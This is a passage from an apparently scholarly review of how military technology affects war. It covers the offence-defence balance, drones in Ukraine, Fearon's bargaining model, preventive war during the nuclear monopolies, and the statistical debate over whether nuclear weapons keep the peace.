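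This explains why the balance between attack and defence alone predicts so little over long periods. It also contradicts Jervis's more hopeful suggestion that states could prove their peaceful intentions by buying defensive weapons, since an aggressor could buy the same weapons as a disguise. Blagden considers what particular forces can do in a given place and time, rather than trying to classify whole eras as favouring attack or defence.

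This makes the balance between attack and defence hard to tell apart from ordinary military strength, which Blagden concedes is closely related. His claim is also hard to test. He writes that whenever a war occurs, conditions must have been good enough for at least one side to gamble on violence. This repeats the circularity Levy identified, unless someone can show beforehand what the attacker thought its chances were.

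### Conventional deterrence and precision weapons

In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), John Mearsheimer studied how governments decided whether to attack with non-nuclear forces. He found that they cared less about the number of tanks on each side than about the kind of war they expected. They usually held back if they expected a war of attrition, in which each side wears the other down. Deterrence was most likely to fail when they thought they could win by blitzkrieg, a fast armoured advance that breaks through the front and causes the defence behind it to collapse.

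Germany's decisions in 1939 and 1940 are his best evidence. After conquering Poland, Hitler wanted to attack in the west that autumn, but his generals had no plan that promised a decisive victory. Germany attacked in May 1940, once they had one. Its tanks and Hitler's ambition had changed little in between. Britain and France had similarly stayed on the defensive because they saw no way to win quickly.

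Mearsheimer also described a limited-aims strategy, in which a state seizes some territory by surprise and then defends it. Weapons that help defenders make this strategy more attractive, because the attacker becomes the defender as soon as it stops advancing. Strong defence therefore does not necessarily bring peace.

Guided weapons seemed at first to help defenders. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, Egyptian infantry with guided missiles destroyed many Israeli tanks, and Mearsheimer argued a few years later that such missiles would make a Soviet blitzkrieg in Europe harder. In the 1991 Gulf War, guided weapons seemed to help the attacker. After more than five weeks of bombing, the American-led coalition drove one of the world's largest armies out of Kuwait in a hundred hours of ground fighting and lost very few soldiers.

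Fearon's distinction between the offence-defence balance and the balance of power matters for interpreting the 1991 Gulf War. Only the coalition had large numbers of precision weapons and control of the air, so the war showed that it was far stronger than Iraq, but not whether precision helps attackers when both sides have it. The military analyst Stephen Biddle adds that Iraqi troops made mistakes that the coalition's technology could exploit, such as building exposed positions and failing to arrange adequate warning of attacks. A better-trained army might have lost much more slowly. China has since built precision missiles to hit ships and air bases far from its coast, and these could keep away either an attacker or a country coming to another's defence.

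### Drones in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began as the kind of war that, in Mearsheimer's theory, deterrence cannot prevent. Moscow expected to take Kyiv within days and sent armoured columns and airborne troops towards it. Ukraine already had anti-tank missiles and some drones, but these did not deter Russia, which expected the Ukrainian government to collapse before the weapons could make a difference.

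Both sides later obtained precision weapons in large numbers. From the summer of 2022, Ukraine used American guided rockets to strike Russian depots and bridges, which helped it force a Russian withdrawal from the city of Kherson. In this case precision helped the attacker. Russian jamming then made several Western guided munitions much less accurate, and by 2024 cheap drones were doing much of what guided shells and missiles had done before.

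There is good evidence that drones have made it harder to advance. Observation drones watch the front almost continuously, so an attacker can rarely gather tanks and troops unnoticed. Pilots then use cameras to steer small explosive drones into vehicles many kilometres behind the line. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in February 2025 that such drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They reported that 60 to 80 per cent of these Ukrainian drones failed to reach their targets, and that drones worked best in combination with artillery.

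Russia's slow advance fits this. It took roughly 5,000 square kilometres in 2025, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine. Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calculated in January 2026 that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced 15 to 70 metres a day. They put Russian casualties since the invasion at nearly 1.2 million, including the wounded.

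Drones are only part of the reason for the slow advance, because the front had hardened before they dominated it. Ukraine's large 2023 offensive stalled against minefields, artillery and attack helicopters. Both sides had strong air defences, so neither air force could operate freely over the other's territory. Ukraine also came to rely on drones partly because it ran short of shells. The shortage raised drones' share of the destruction, so a high share does not prove that they stop attacks better than artillery would have.

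Biddle argued in 2023 that results in the Ukraine war varied too much for technology to explain them. Russia overran a large part of Ukraine in the first weeks. In September 2022, Ukraine retook thousands of square kilometres near Kharkiv within days, where Russian lines were thin. Attacks failed against deep, well-prepared defences with reserves behind them. Drones have become far more common since he wrote, and the front has moved less, so technology probably explains more now. But in August 2024, Ukraine surprised Russia and seized about a thousand square kilometres of its Kursk region.

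Drones can also help the side that is advancing, as later fighting in Kursk showed. Early in 2025, Russian crews attacked the few roads that supplied the Ukrainian troops there, using drones controlled through a thin optical cable, which cannot be jammed. Short of supplies, the Ukrainians lost most of the territory they had taken. In Pokrovsk that autumn, Russian soldiers slipped between thinly held Ukrainian positions in groups of two or three, often in fog that hid them from the air. In February 2026, after Russian units lost access to the Starlink satellite network, Ukrainian troops retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, according to the news agency AFP. That advance suggests that drone defences depend heavily on communications, which an opponent can attack.

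Evidence up to early 2026 suggests that drones make large armoured offensives very difficult. Slow infantry attacks with heavy casualties are somewhat less difficult. This advantage to defenders did not prevent the war in Ukraine, which began before anyone had seen its full effect. Strong defence can deter an invasion only if the potential invader expects it. Once the war began, the advantage seems to have prolonged it. Neither side could break through, so Ukraine survived and Russia kept most of the territory it had seized. Leaders who learn only after invading that conquest is hard may keep fighting because admitting failure can look worse to them than another year of losses.

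### How far the lessons of Ukraine extend

The war in Ukraine cannot show whether drones would deter a great-power war, because only one great power is fighting in it openly. The United States and its allies have armed Ukraine but kept their own forces out. Fear of nuclear escalation explains that decision more plausibly than fear of Russian drones.

The war in Ukraine gives better evidence about how wars are fought. Both armies are large, have industrial support from abroad, and have copied each other's methods within months. That is closer to a contest between equals than anything in Iraq. But two great powers might fight mainly at sea and in the air. In a war over Taiwan, an invader would have to cross more than a hundred kilometres of open water. Small drones could make that crossing deadlier for ships, but it already favoured the defender. A power that destroyed the other side's air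 defences early might also avoid the kind of stalemate reached on the ground in Ukraine.

European armies had similar trouble interpreting the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, another war in which only one side was a great power on Levy's list. Their observers in Manchuria saw machine guns, trenches and barbed wire inflict terrible losses on Japanese infantry, but they also saw the Japanese keep attacking and win. Many officers concluded that an army with enough courage could still take a defended position, and wrote that lesson into the plans they used in 1914.

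## New weapons, shifting power and preventive war

A weapon can lead to a preventive war before anyone has built it, whether it favours attack or defence. This raises the question of why the two sides don't make a deal rather than fight.

### Why a deal can fail

The calculation in the first section compares the value of attacking with a fixed value of peace. But a rival that wants to avoid war can raise the value of peace, for example by giving up territory. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) built the bargaining model of war on this point. War destroys things both sides value, so both would usually prefer some agreement to fighting.

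In his example, two states have to divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them, so any split that gives both at least $31 is better for both. More generally, suppose state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, as shares of the stake. Both prefer peace if A gets a share between

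*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

A more destructive weapon increases the losses from fighting, which widens the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war. A state that expects 30 from attacking and 20 from peace has a reason to demand more, but it doesn't yet have a reason to fight.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments miss such deals. One is that they have private information about their own strength and an incentive to bluff. If both states in the example are sure they would win, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Japan had good intelligence on Russian forces in the Far East and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia thought Japan would not dare to attack and conceded little. Japan could not simply announce its strength, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining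 how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A state with a secret weapon has the same problem, because the weapon cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it, but revealing it gives the rival time to prepare.

The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides agree about their strength. In 1914, for example, Germany and Austria-Hungary could not rely on Russia to show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. In this account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

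Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of conflict to large, rapid shifts in power. An obvious cause of such a shift is a rival's military growth. Giving up strategic land, such as the Golan Heights, also shifts power, because the new owner is stronger in the next dispute. A first strike does too, because the side that waits loses much of its strength at once. If the state that attacked first in the $100 example had a 75 per cent chance of winning, attacking would be worth $55 to each state, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Fearon doubts that leaders have faced such an extreme case, even in July 1914. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies the commitment problem to a race for AI far more capable than people.

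Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may prefer to fight one war that removes the threat rather than pay that cost forever. A peace that depends on constantly replacing expensive weapons could create this motive.

The bargaining model is better at explaining what makes war possible than at predicting particular wars. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war. He compares explaining why a given crisis led to war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

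### Levy on the preventive motive

Jack Levy's 1987 article *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* describes the same problem from the declining state's side. Levy treats prevention as a motive rather than a type of war, because governments usually have several reasons for fighting. The motive is stronger if a government expects a large decline that it cannot stop, thinks a later war is likely and believes it can still win.

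The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Levy argued that the preventive motive is rarely enough to cause a war by itself, and Fearon agrees in the case of 1914. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fear of Russia's growth made them willing to risk a war, which is different from setting out to start one.

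Levy's view also fits the many shifts in power that led to no war. A state that has already fallen behind may see nothing to gain by attacking early. In *The Preventive War that Never Happened*, Levy and Norrin Ripsman examined one such case, the response of Britain and France to the rise of Germany in the 1930s. Britain thought it was too weak to fight and hoped to be stronger after rearming, so it had a reason to wait.

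### How large a shift brings war

A numerical version of Fearon's model shows how the size of the shift and the cost of war interact. Two states dispute something worth 1 in each period, such as a year. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*, but from next year only with probability *p* − Δ. The winner keeps the whole stake permanently, and the cost of war lowers the declining state's payoff by *c* in every period. It values a payoff next year at *δ* times the same payoff today.

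War today is therefore worth *p* − *c* every year, which adds up to (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*). To keep the peace, the rising state can offer at most the whole stake this year, which is worth 1. From next year, it will concede only what it must to avoid war. That is *p* − Δ − *c* a year, or nothing if this figure is negative. The declining state fights now if

(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) > 1 + *δ* · max(0, *p* − Δ − *c*)/(1 − *δ*).

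Suppose *δ* is 0.9, *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, so war is worth 4 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will fall by five percentage points, peace is worth 4.15 and it accepts the decline. If the chance will fall by ten points, peace is worth only 3.7 and it attacks. It prefers war if the fall exceeds about seven points. A shift this small can cause war because the rising state's concession lasts one year, while the declining state's loss is permanent.

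The table gives the smallest shift that causes war at different costs.

| Yearly cost of war (*c*) | Value of war today | Smallest fall in the chance of winning that brings war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 6.7 points |
| 0.2 | 3 | 7.8 points |
| 0.3 | 2 | 8.9 points |
| 0.4 | 1 | None |

At a cost of 0.4 or more, war is worth no more than a single year's concession, so the state keeps the peace even if it expects to become powerless. Below that level, tripling the cost from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the threshold by only about two points.

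Speed matters too. At a cost of 0.1, a fall of 20 points brings war if it happens in one year but not if it is spread evenly over four, because the rising state can then compensate its rival for each year's loss as it happens.

High costs can therefore deter preventive war, but a new weapon may bring it back. Suppose two states could devastate each other, so that *c* is 0.4. One of them invents a way to disarm the other at low cost, and expects the other to copy it within a year. If the invention lowers the inventor's cost to 0.2, an expected fall of eight points is enough for war. In this model, the dangerous weapon gives its owner a temporary lead and also lowers the cost of victory.

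The model leaves out allies, moral objections and mistakes about the numbers. It also assumes that the rising state cannot limit its own growth in power. Fearon notes that the state might avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength, much as European powers once let rivals take territory to balance their own gains. This is harder when the strength comes from a weapon, because a state that hands over its bombs still knows how to build them.

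### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually. Some people concluded that the United States should use its advantage while it lasted. In the late 1940s the British philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. In August 1950 the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, went further and publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, which he said would make Americans "the first aggressors for peace". The Truman administration disowned the speech. Soon afterwards the air force suspended Orvil Anderson, head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if someone gave him the order.

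In 1946 the United States proposed a deal to prevent the shift in power. The plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, would have put atomic energy under international control. But the United States wanted inspections to be working before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither trusted the other to carry out its part later.

The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, partly because the bomb was less useful than it seemed and had not made a war easy to win. The country had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, with few aircraft able to carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per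 cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. A government that expects its lead to last four more years has less reason to start a war immediately to preserve it.

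The motive for preventive war grew stronger after the American nuclear monopoly ended. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, while the Soviet arsenal was small but growing. Istomin (2022) notes in *Innovation Mirage* that American leaders seriously considered striking first in these years. He relies on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work on declassified records did much to show how widely officials discussed the idea. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memo to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. The following year a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering a deliberate war before the Soviet thermonuclear threat became serious.

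The government rejected preventive war each time. NSC 68, a major policy paper of 1950, argued that a surprise attack would be morally repugnant to many Americans and would probably not bring a quick victory. In June 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a ruined and starving country stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. His question points to a problem that simple calculations of victory leave out, which is that a conqueror has to deal with the country it has ruined.

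These reasons overlapped, so the case cannot show which of them was decisive. It is evidence against the idea that a monopoly on a superweapon must lead to preventive war. But it is only weak evidence that a more powerful monopoly would be equally harmless, because American planners doubted that theirs could win such a war.

### China's bomb

The United States faced a similar decision over China in the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave danger. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

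In a 1964 State Department study, Robert Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. He expected the United States to remain far stronger and thought China was unlikely to use the weapon unless someone attacked it first. In September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

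Bombing the suspected plutonium plant might not have stopped the Chinese test anyway. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese used enriched uranium. An attacker that doesn't know where all the important sites are may suffer the political and military consequences of war without preventing the shift in power.

Five years later the Soviet Union considered attacking the same target. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969, and China now had a small nuclear arsenal. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. He argued that this would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades. The CIA director soon told journalists that the Soviet Union was also sounding out other communist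 governments.

It is still unclear how seriously Soviet leaders considered attacking China. According to the memoirs of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, the defence minister favoured a massive nuclear attack, while another senior officer warned that it could lead to a long war with a vast country. Shevchenko's account is hard to check. The soundings may have been a way to frighten China into negotiating, and if so they partly succeeded. The Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September and border talks began in October, but China kept its weapons.

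The nuclear programmes that governments did attack belonged to weaker states without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of these states could retaliate on the scale that the Soviet Union or China could. This fits the idea that governments hold back from preventive attacks when they expect heavy losses, though a few very different cases cannot prove it.

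### Do new weapons bring war?

Istomin argues that Europe saw more war in periods of rapid invention, as one might expect if a weapon can shift power quickly. In his theory, the novelty of weapons matters more than whether they help attackers or defenders. New weapons lead governments to disagree about who is stronger, to believe that better equipment can make up for smaller numbers, and to fear that an advantage will soon disappear.

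He lists four violent periods and the changes in land warfare that preceded them.

| Period | New technology | Main wars |
|---|---|---|
| 1789–1815 | Mobile artillery | French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars |
| 1853–71 | Rifled breech-loading guns, steel artillery, railways, telegraph | Crimean War to Franco-Prussian War |
| 1904–18 | Automatic weapons, quick-firing artillery, motor transport, aerial reconnaissance | Russo-Japanese War, First World War |
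| 1936–45 | Armoured vehicles, ground-attack aircraft, radio | Spanish Civil War, Soviet-Japanese clashes, Second World War |

France's decision to declare war on Prussia in 1870 is one of his best examples. The new French rifle had twice the range of the Prussian one, and France also had an early machine gun and a dense railway network. It feared that Prussia would soon catch up, and hoped to attack before the larger German forces had fully mobilised. But France had underestimated Prussia's new steel artillery, which proved better than the French guns, and France lost the war.

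The broader pattern is less convincing, partly because Istomin adjusts the periods to fit the wars. Van Evera dated the third violent period from 1890, but Istomin moves its start to 1904 because the leading powers did not fight one another before then. That removes 14 peaceful years in which armies had smokeless powder and could already buy Maxim's machine gun. He also leaves out navies, although he acknowledges that they changed rapidly in the late nineteenth century while Europe was at peace. A researcher with enough freedom to choose which inventions count can find important ones before almost any modern war.

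Istomin accepts that technology did little to cause the wars of 1789 to 1815, and that new weapons are neither necessary nor sufficient for war. He regards the Cold War as the hardest case for his theory, because weapons changed constantly and the superpowers never fought. He argues that these changes came in separate waves, which led to crises such as the one over Cuba, while earlier wars followed several changes at once. But in the late 1960s and early 1970s, missile defences and missiles with several warheads arrived together, and relations between the superpowers improved. The theory also becomes much easier to confirm if crises count as evidence in place of wars. Nuclear deterrence is a simpler explanation of why the crises did not lead to war.

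Rivalry could also cause both the weapons and the wars, as Levy and Thompson's theory implies. The German war minister complained in April 1913 that Russia had 400,000 more men than the year before. He largely feared the size of Russia's army, which Russia was expanding because of the same rivalry that led to war.

Even so, the idea that new weapons cause misjudgment has some support. Fearon points out that rational leaders should lower their estimate of victory when an opponent refuses to back down, since the opponent may know something they don't. He knew of no clear case of leaders doing this in a crisis. If leaders are this slow to revise their views of military strength, untested weapons make misjudgment more likely. Istomin's evidence supports misjudgment as an explanation for particular decisions, such as France's decision to go to war in 1870, better than it supports a general link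 between invention and war.

### Who gets the weapon

Kroenig argues that scholars pay too much attention to weapons and too little to which states acquire them. He thinks governments mostly use new technology for aims they already had. In his view, the United States and its allies want to preserve the existing international order, so new weapons would strengthen peace if they were the ones to acquire them. China and Russia want to change that order, and might use a new advantage to seize territory from a neighbour before the United States could respond. The resulting war could become nuclear. An invention that affects only conventional fighting around Taiwan or in Eastern Europe could therefore be as dangerous as one that threatens nuclear forces.

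Kroenig is right to emphasise the balance of power, which explains why the same invention can worry a government when one country has it and reassure it when another does. But a state can have a preventive motive without wanting to change the existing order. The declining state in the worked example may want only to keep what it has. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union and China because they feared losing a favourable position. Their decision not to attack is some evidence for Kroenig's confidence in American restraint, though the likely toll of an attack was among their reasons.

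Kroenig also argues that obvious superiority is more stable than equality, because it leaves less doubt about who would win. He cites research that associates equal power with conflict and unequal power with peace. Yet he reports that Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. These included the crises over Berlin and Cuba, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons. Superiority didn't prevent those crises, though it may have helped keep them from becoming wars.

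Kroenig recommends that democracies invest more in new technology and use export controls to deny it to China and Russia. These policies should reduce the motive for preventive war if they preserve the current balance. But if they create a new lead that makes China expect to fall rapidly behind, China becomes the declining state and has a reason to act over Taiwan before its chances get worse. The commitment problem would then make any American promise of restraint less credible.

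## How nuclear retaliation deters, and the evidence that it has

A government starts a preventive war only if it expects to win with bearable losses. Once both rivals have nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, neither can reasonably expect that. This is the best argument for technological peace.

The American strategist Bernard Brodie made the case for deterrence within a year of Hiroshima. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), he wrote that armed forces had so far existed to win wars, but that from now on their chief purpose "must be to avert them". Above all, he wanted the United States to be sure it could hit back after an attack. He also expected the size of an arsenal to matter less. If 2,000 bombs could destroy a country's economy, a side with 6,000 would have little advantage over a side with 2,000.

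### Why the bomb should deter better than earlier weapons

Earlier weapons failed to frighten governments partly because the losses they would cause were uncertain and came late. By the time the leaders who went to war in 1914 knew how long it would last, they saw the deaths already suffered as a reason to keep fighting.

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, so most of the damage would be done before either side had gained anything. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that even the losing side could inflict this damage, so military superiority no longer protected anyone.

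Kenneth Waltz thought that leaders could hardly misjudge a war against a nuclear power. To be deterred, a government only has to believe that a few warheads would probably get through. It doesn't need to compare armies accurately, as Russia failed to do before its war with Japan in 1904. Waltz concluded in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make war rarer, a view that most governments and many scholars reject.

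John Lewis Gaddis, the historian who popularised the phrase "long peace", added that nuclear war would threaten the people who decide on it. He wrote that the weapons made leaders confront "the prospect of their own mortality", as quoted in an E-International Relations essay on his work. Kaiser Wilhelm II, by contrast, lived for another 22 years in the Netherlands after losing a world war in 1918. Gaddis thought that peace also depended on bipolarity, on the superpowers' economic independence from each other, and on the spy satellites that each side allowed to pass overhead.

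In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Robert Jervis argued that if nuclear retaliation deters, nuclear powers should not fight each other, serious crises between them should be rare, and the existing division of territory should be hard to change by force.

A threat of retaliation also has to be believable. If the Soviet army had seized West Berlin, an American nuclear attack would have invited the destruction of American cities, and the Soviet government knew this. Schelling argued that a state can deter an attack without promising a response that would lead to its own destruction. It can put troops in the path of an advance or raise its level of alert, which creates some chance of a nuclear war that nobody has chosen. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance."

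Even a small risk of nuclear war can deter an attack. The state from the first section values peace at 20 and expects 30 from attacking. If it values nuclear war at −1,000, a 1 per cent risk of one lowers the expected value of attacking to 19.7, making peace the better choice.

Conventional forces still matter in this kind of contest. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a war that could become nuclear by accident. Stronger armies improve a state's odds of winning, but they also change how long the fighting lasts and therefore how likely an accident is. Schram finds that a state may consequently need larger conventional forces to deter an attack than it would without the nuclear risk.

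A government that dislikes being vulnerable to nuclear attack, and tries to escape that vulnerability, can still fear retaliation. This weakens the objection of some critics, who doubt that the Soviet Union ever accepted the logic of mutual destruction. The E-International Relations essay cites the strategist Donald Brennan, who observed that many people in Washington worried that American missile defences would upset the balance, while nobody in Moscow seemed to worry about Soviet ones.

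### Mueller's case that the bomb was unnecessary

John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the superpowers would have stayed at peace even without nuclear weapons. In his account, leaders after 1945 remembered what a world war was like and did not want another. The United States and the Soviet Union had also won the last one, and both were broadly satisfied with the result. Even a conventional war would have been ruinous enough to deter them. Soviet leaders had seen American factories supply the Allied armies and knew that those factories could do it again.

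Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and major conventional war to jumping from a fifth-floor one. The higher jump is worse, but hardly anyone who enjoys life would choose either.

Robert Johansen added to the point about satisfied victors, according to E-International Relations, by noting that the United States and the Soviet Union had no border conflicts, stranded ethnic minorities or serious quarrels over natural resources. Paul Diehl found that a quarter of the disputes between neighbouring states from 1816 to 1980 escalated to war, compared with 2 per cent of those between other states. This evidence fits the Cold War less well than it seems to, because the superpowers' armies were neighbours in Germany, where American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a Berlin street in October 1961.

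The early Cold War gives Mueller better support. Richard Ned Lebow, whom the same essay cites, points out that the tensest years, from the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 to the Korean War, came when the Soviet Union had few nuclear weapons or none. Fear of Soviet nuclear retaliation can't explain why the United States held back in those years. President Truman said the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and President Eisenhower worried about how allies would react if he used it. But fear of the American bomb may have restrained the Soviet Union.

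Governments do start ruinous conventional wars, as Germany did in 1939, only 21 years after its last defeat, and this weakens Mueller's comparison of such a war to a jump from a fifth-floor window. A leader who starts a conventional war usually hopes to avoid the ruin that others foresee, and sometimes he is right, as Bismarck was in 1870. A leader who attacks a country with a secure nuclear arsenal has much less reason for that hope. Mueller's argument therefore better explains why cautious, contented governments stayed at peace than what would have restrained a reckless one.

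### What could tell the two explanations apart

Mueller and the deterrence theorists both predict peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, so that peace can't decide between them. Other evidence might:

- **Dissatisfied rivals.** India and Pakistan were not contented victors of 1945, and they still dispute Kashmir. If the bomb is irrelevant, acquiring it should not have changed how they fight.
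- **Fading memory.** If experience of the Second World War kept the peace, the peace should have weakened as the people who remembered it died. The last American president who had fought in it left office in 1993, and no general war has followed. This counts against memory as an explanation, though not against a lasting change in attitudes.
- **Private records.** Documents could show whether leaders in a crisis feared nuclear war in particular or any large war. The Cuban missile crisis is a poor test because it was about nuclear missiles, so these weapons were bound to dominate the discussion. A crisis over territory, such as those over Berlin, is a better one.
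- **Similar opponents, with and without the bomb.** A state that attacks weak countries freely but avoids a nuclear-armed country with a weak army is probably responding to the bomb.

### Counting wars between nuclear states

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared many pairs of states year by year, using a regression to control for other influences on war. The odds of war were much lower when both states had nuclear weapons, but disputes and wars were more likely when only one had them.

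The first of these results depends on very few cases. In Rauchhaus's data, pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons add up to 805 years without a war, while all other pairs add up to 454,814 years with 62 wars (Beiser-McGrath 2020, *Separation and Rare Events*). When one group has no wars, an ordinary regression cannot produce a sensible estimate of the difference and can produce an absurdly large one, such as the estimate in earlier research that nuclear pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight.

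Bell and Miller (2015) challenged that figure in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. Using a method better suited to rare events, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less likely to have smaller clashes. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war. They attribute this to nuclear states expanding their interests after they acquire the bomb.

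The standard correction for this problem can also mislead. Its simplest version adds 0.5 to the count in each cell of the table, which gives the nuclear pairs half a war that never happened. The table shows the effect of this addition, and of counting the 1999 fighting at Kargil, which killed more than 1,000 people, as a war between two nuclear powers.

| Treatment of the 805 nuclear pair-years | Wars | Yearly rate of war | Compared with other pairs |
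|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0 | 0 | Lower |
| Half a case added to each cell | 0.5 | 0.062% | 4.5 times higher |
| Kargil counted as a war | 1 | 0.124% | 9 times higher |

Beiser-McGrath rounds the rates in the second row before comparing them and gets a factor of six. With or without the rounding, a correction for having no wars can make nuclear weapons look dangerous. He recommends a different method that keeps the estimate in the same direction as the data. Rainey's *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2017) shows that the usual correction also tends to make the results look more precise than they are.

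The choice of comparison is a more serious problem. At the rate of war among all other pairs, one would expect about 0.1 wars in 805 pair-years, so even without deterrence there would probably have been none. But most of those other pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have no reason to fight. Great powers before the bomb are a fairer comparison. They fought eight wars with one another between 1815 and 1945, and with roughly 20 pairs at any time, that is about one war every 330 pair-years. At that rate, one would expect two or three wars in 805 pair-years, and the chance of none is about 9 per cent. Counting every pair that fought in the world wars would lower that chance, while leaving out nuclear allies such as Britain and France, which had little reason to fight, would raise it.

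Countries with dangerous enemies are also more likely to build nuclear weapons, which makes the weapons look like a cause of conflict that partly led to them. Gartzke and Jo (2009) studied this problem in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* and suggested that nuclear weapons may have no net effect on how often states have disputes. If rivals adjust their bargains to account for a new arsenal, the bomb may change who gets what without changing how often they fight. In support, they found that other countries give nuclear states more diplomatic recognition. A later team reproduced Gartzke and Jo's estimate exactly from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not that the bomb caused the recognition.

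*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a reanalysis of Bell and Miller's study, criticises pooling such different pairs. With methods that allow for the differences, the evidence that the bomb emboldens its owner becomes weaker, but nuclear-armed states are consistently less likely to be the targets of military disputes. This last finding is the most direct statistical support for deterrence in these studies, but it covers all disputes, most of which were never likely to become great-power wars.

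### Defending and taking

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to see whether nuclear weapons also help a state get its way. In each case, one state demanded that another give something up or change its behaviour. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and states without them about 32 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are good for defence but poor for coercion, because few people believe that a government would start a nuclear war to take territory.

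The two success rates are hard to compare because nuclear states may make bolder demands. A weak country that fears a nuclear power may also give in before anyone makes an open threat, so the data would leave out the easiest successes.

Kroenig used a smaller set of 20 nuclear crises and found that the side with more warheads usually did better. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins reanalyses that evidence and finds that the result depends heavily on how one codes the crises and which model one uses. Second-strike capability is more consistently associated with success, as Brodie would have expected, but Higgins warns against drawing firm conclusions from so little data.

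### When safety from nuclear war permits smaller wars

If neither side in a rivalry expects the other to start a nuclear war, both may feel freer to fight a limited war. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, traces the idea to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who stated it in 1956, and to Glenn Snyder, who set out its logic in 1965. American strategists feared that the Soviet Union would feel safe enough to invade Western Europe. Many therefore wanted to "couple" conventional war to nuclear war, which meant deliberately raising the risk that a conventional war would turn nuclear.

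The earlier example illustrates the paradox. A full invasion with a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war has an expected value of about −22, less than the 20 that peace is worth, so the state does not attempt it. Seizing a border district might be worth 28 and carry only a 0.3 per cent risk of nuclear war. Its expected value is about 25, so the state goes ahead.

In Robert Powell's 2015 model, a challenger chooses how much force to use. More force improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of nuclear war. This trade-off can help a weak state that cares more about the dispute. India could defeat Pakistan in a large conventional war, but it may hold back if such a war might turn nuclear, so Pakistan can risk a small attack. Jervis was less convinced that nuclear stability makes conventional war more likely, because an attacker can't be sure that a small war will stay small.

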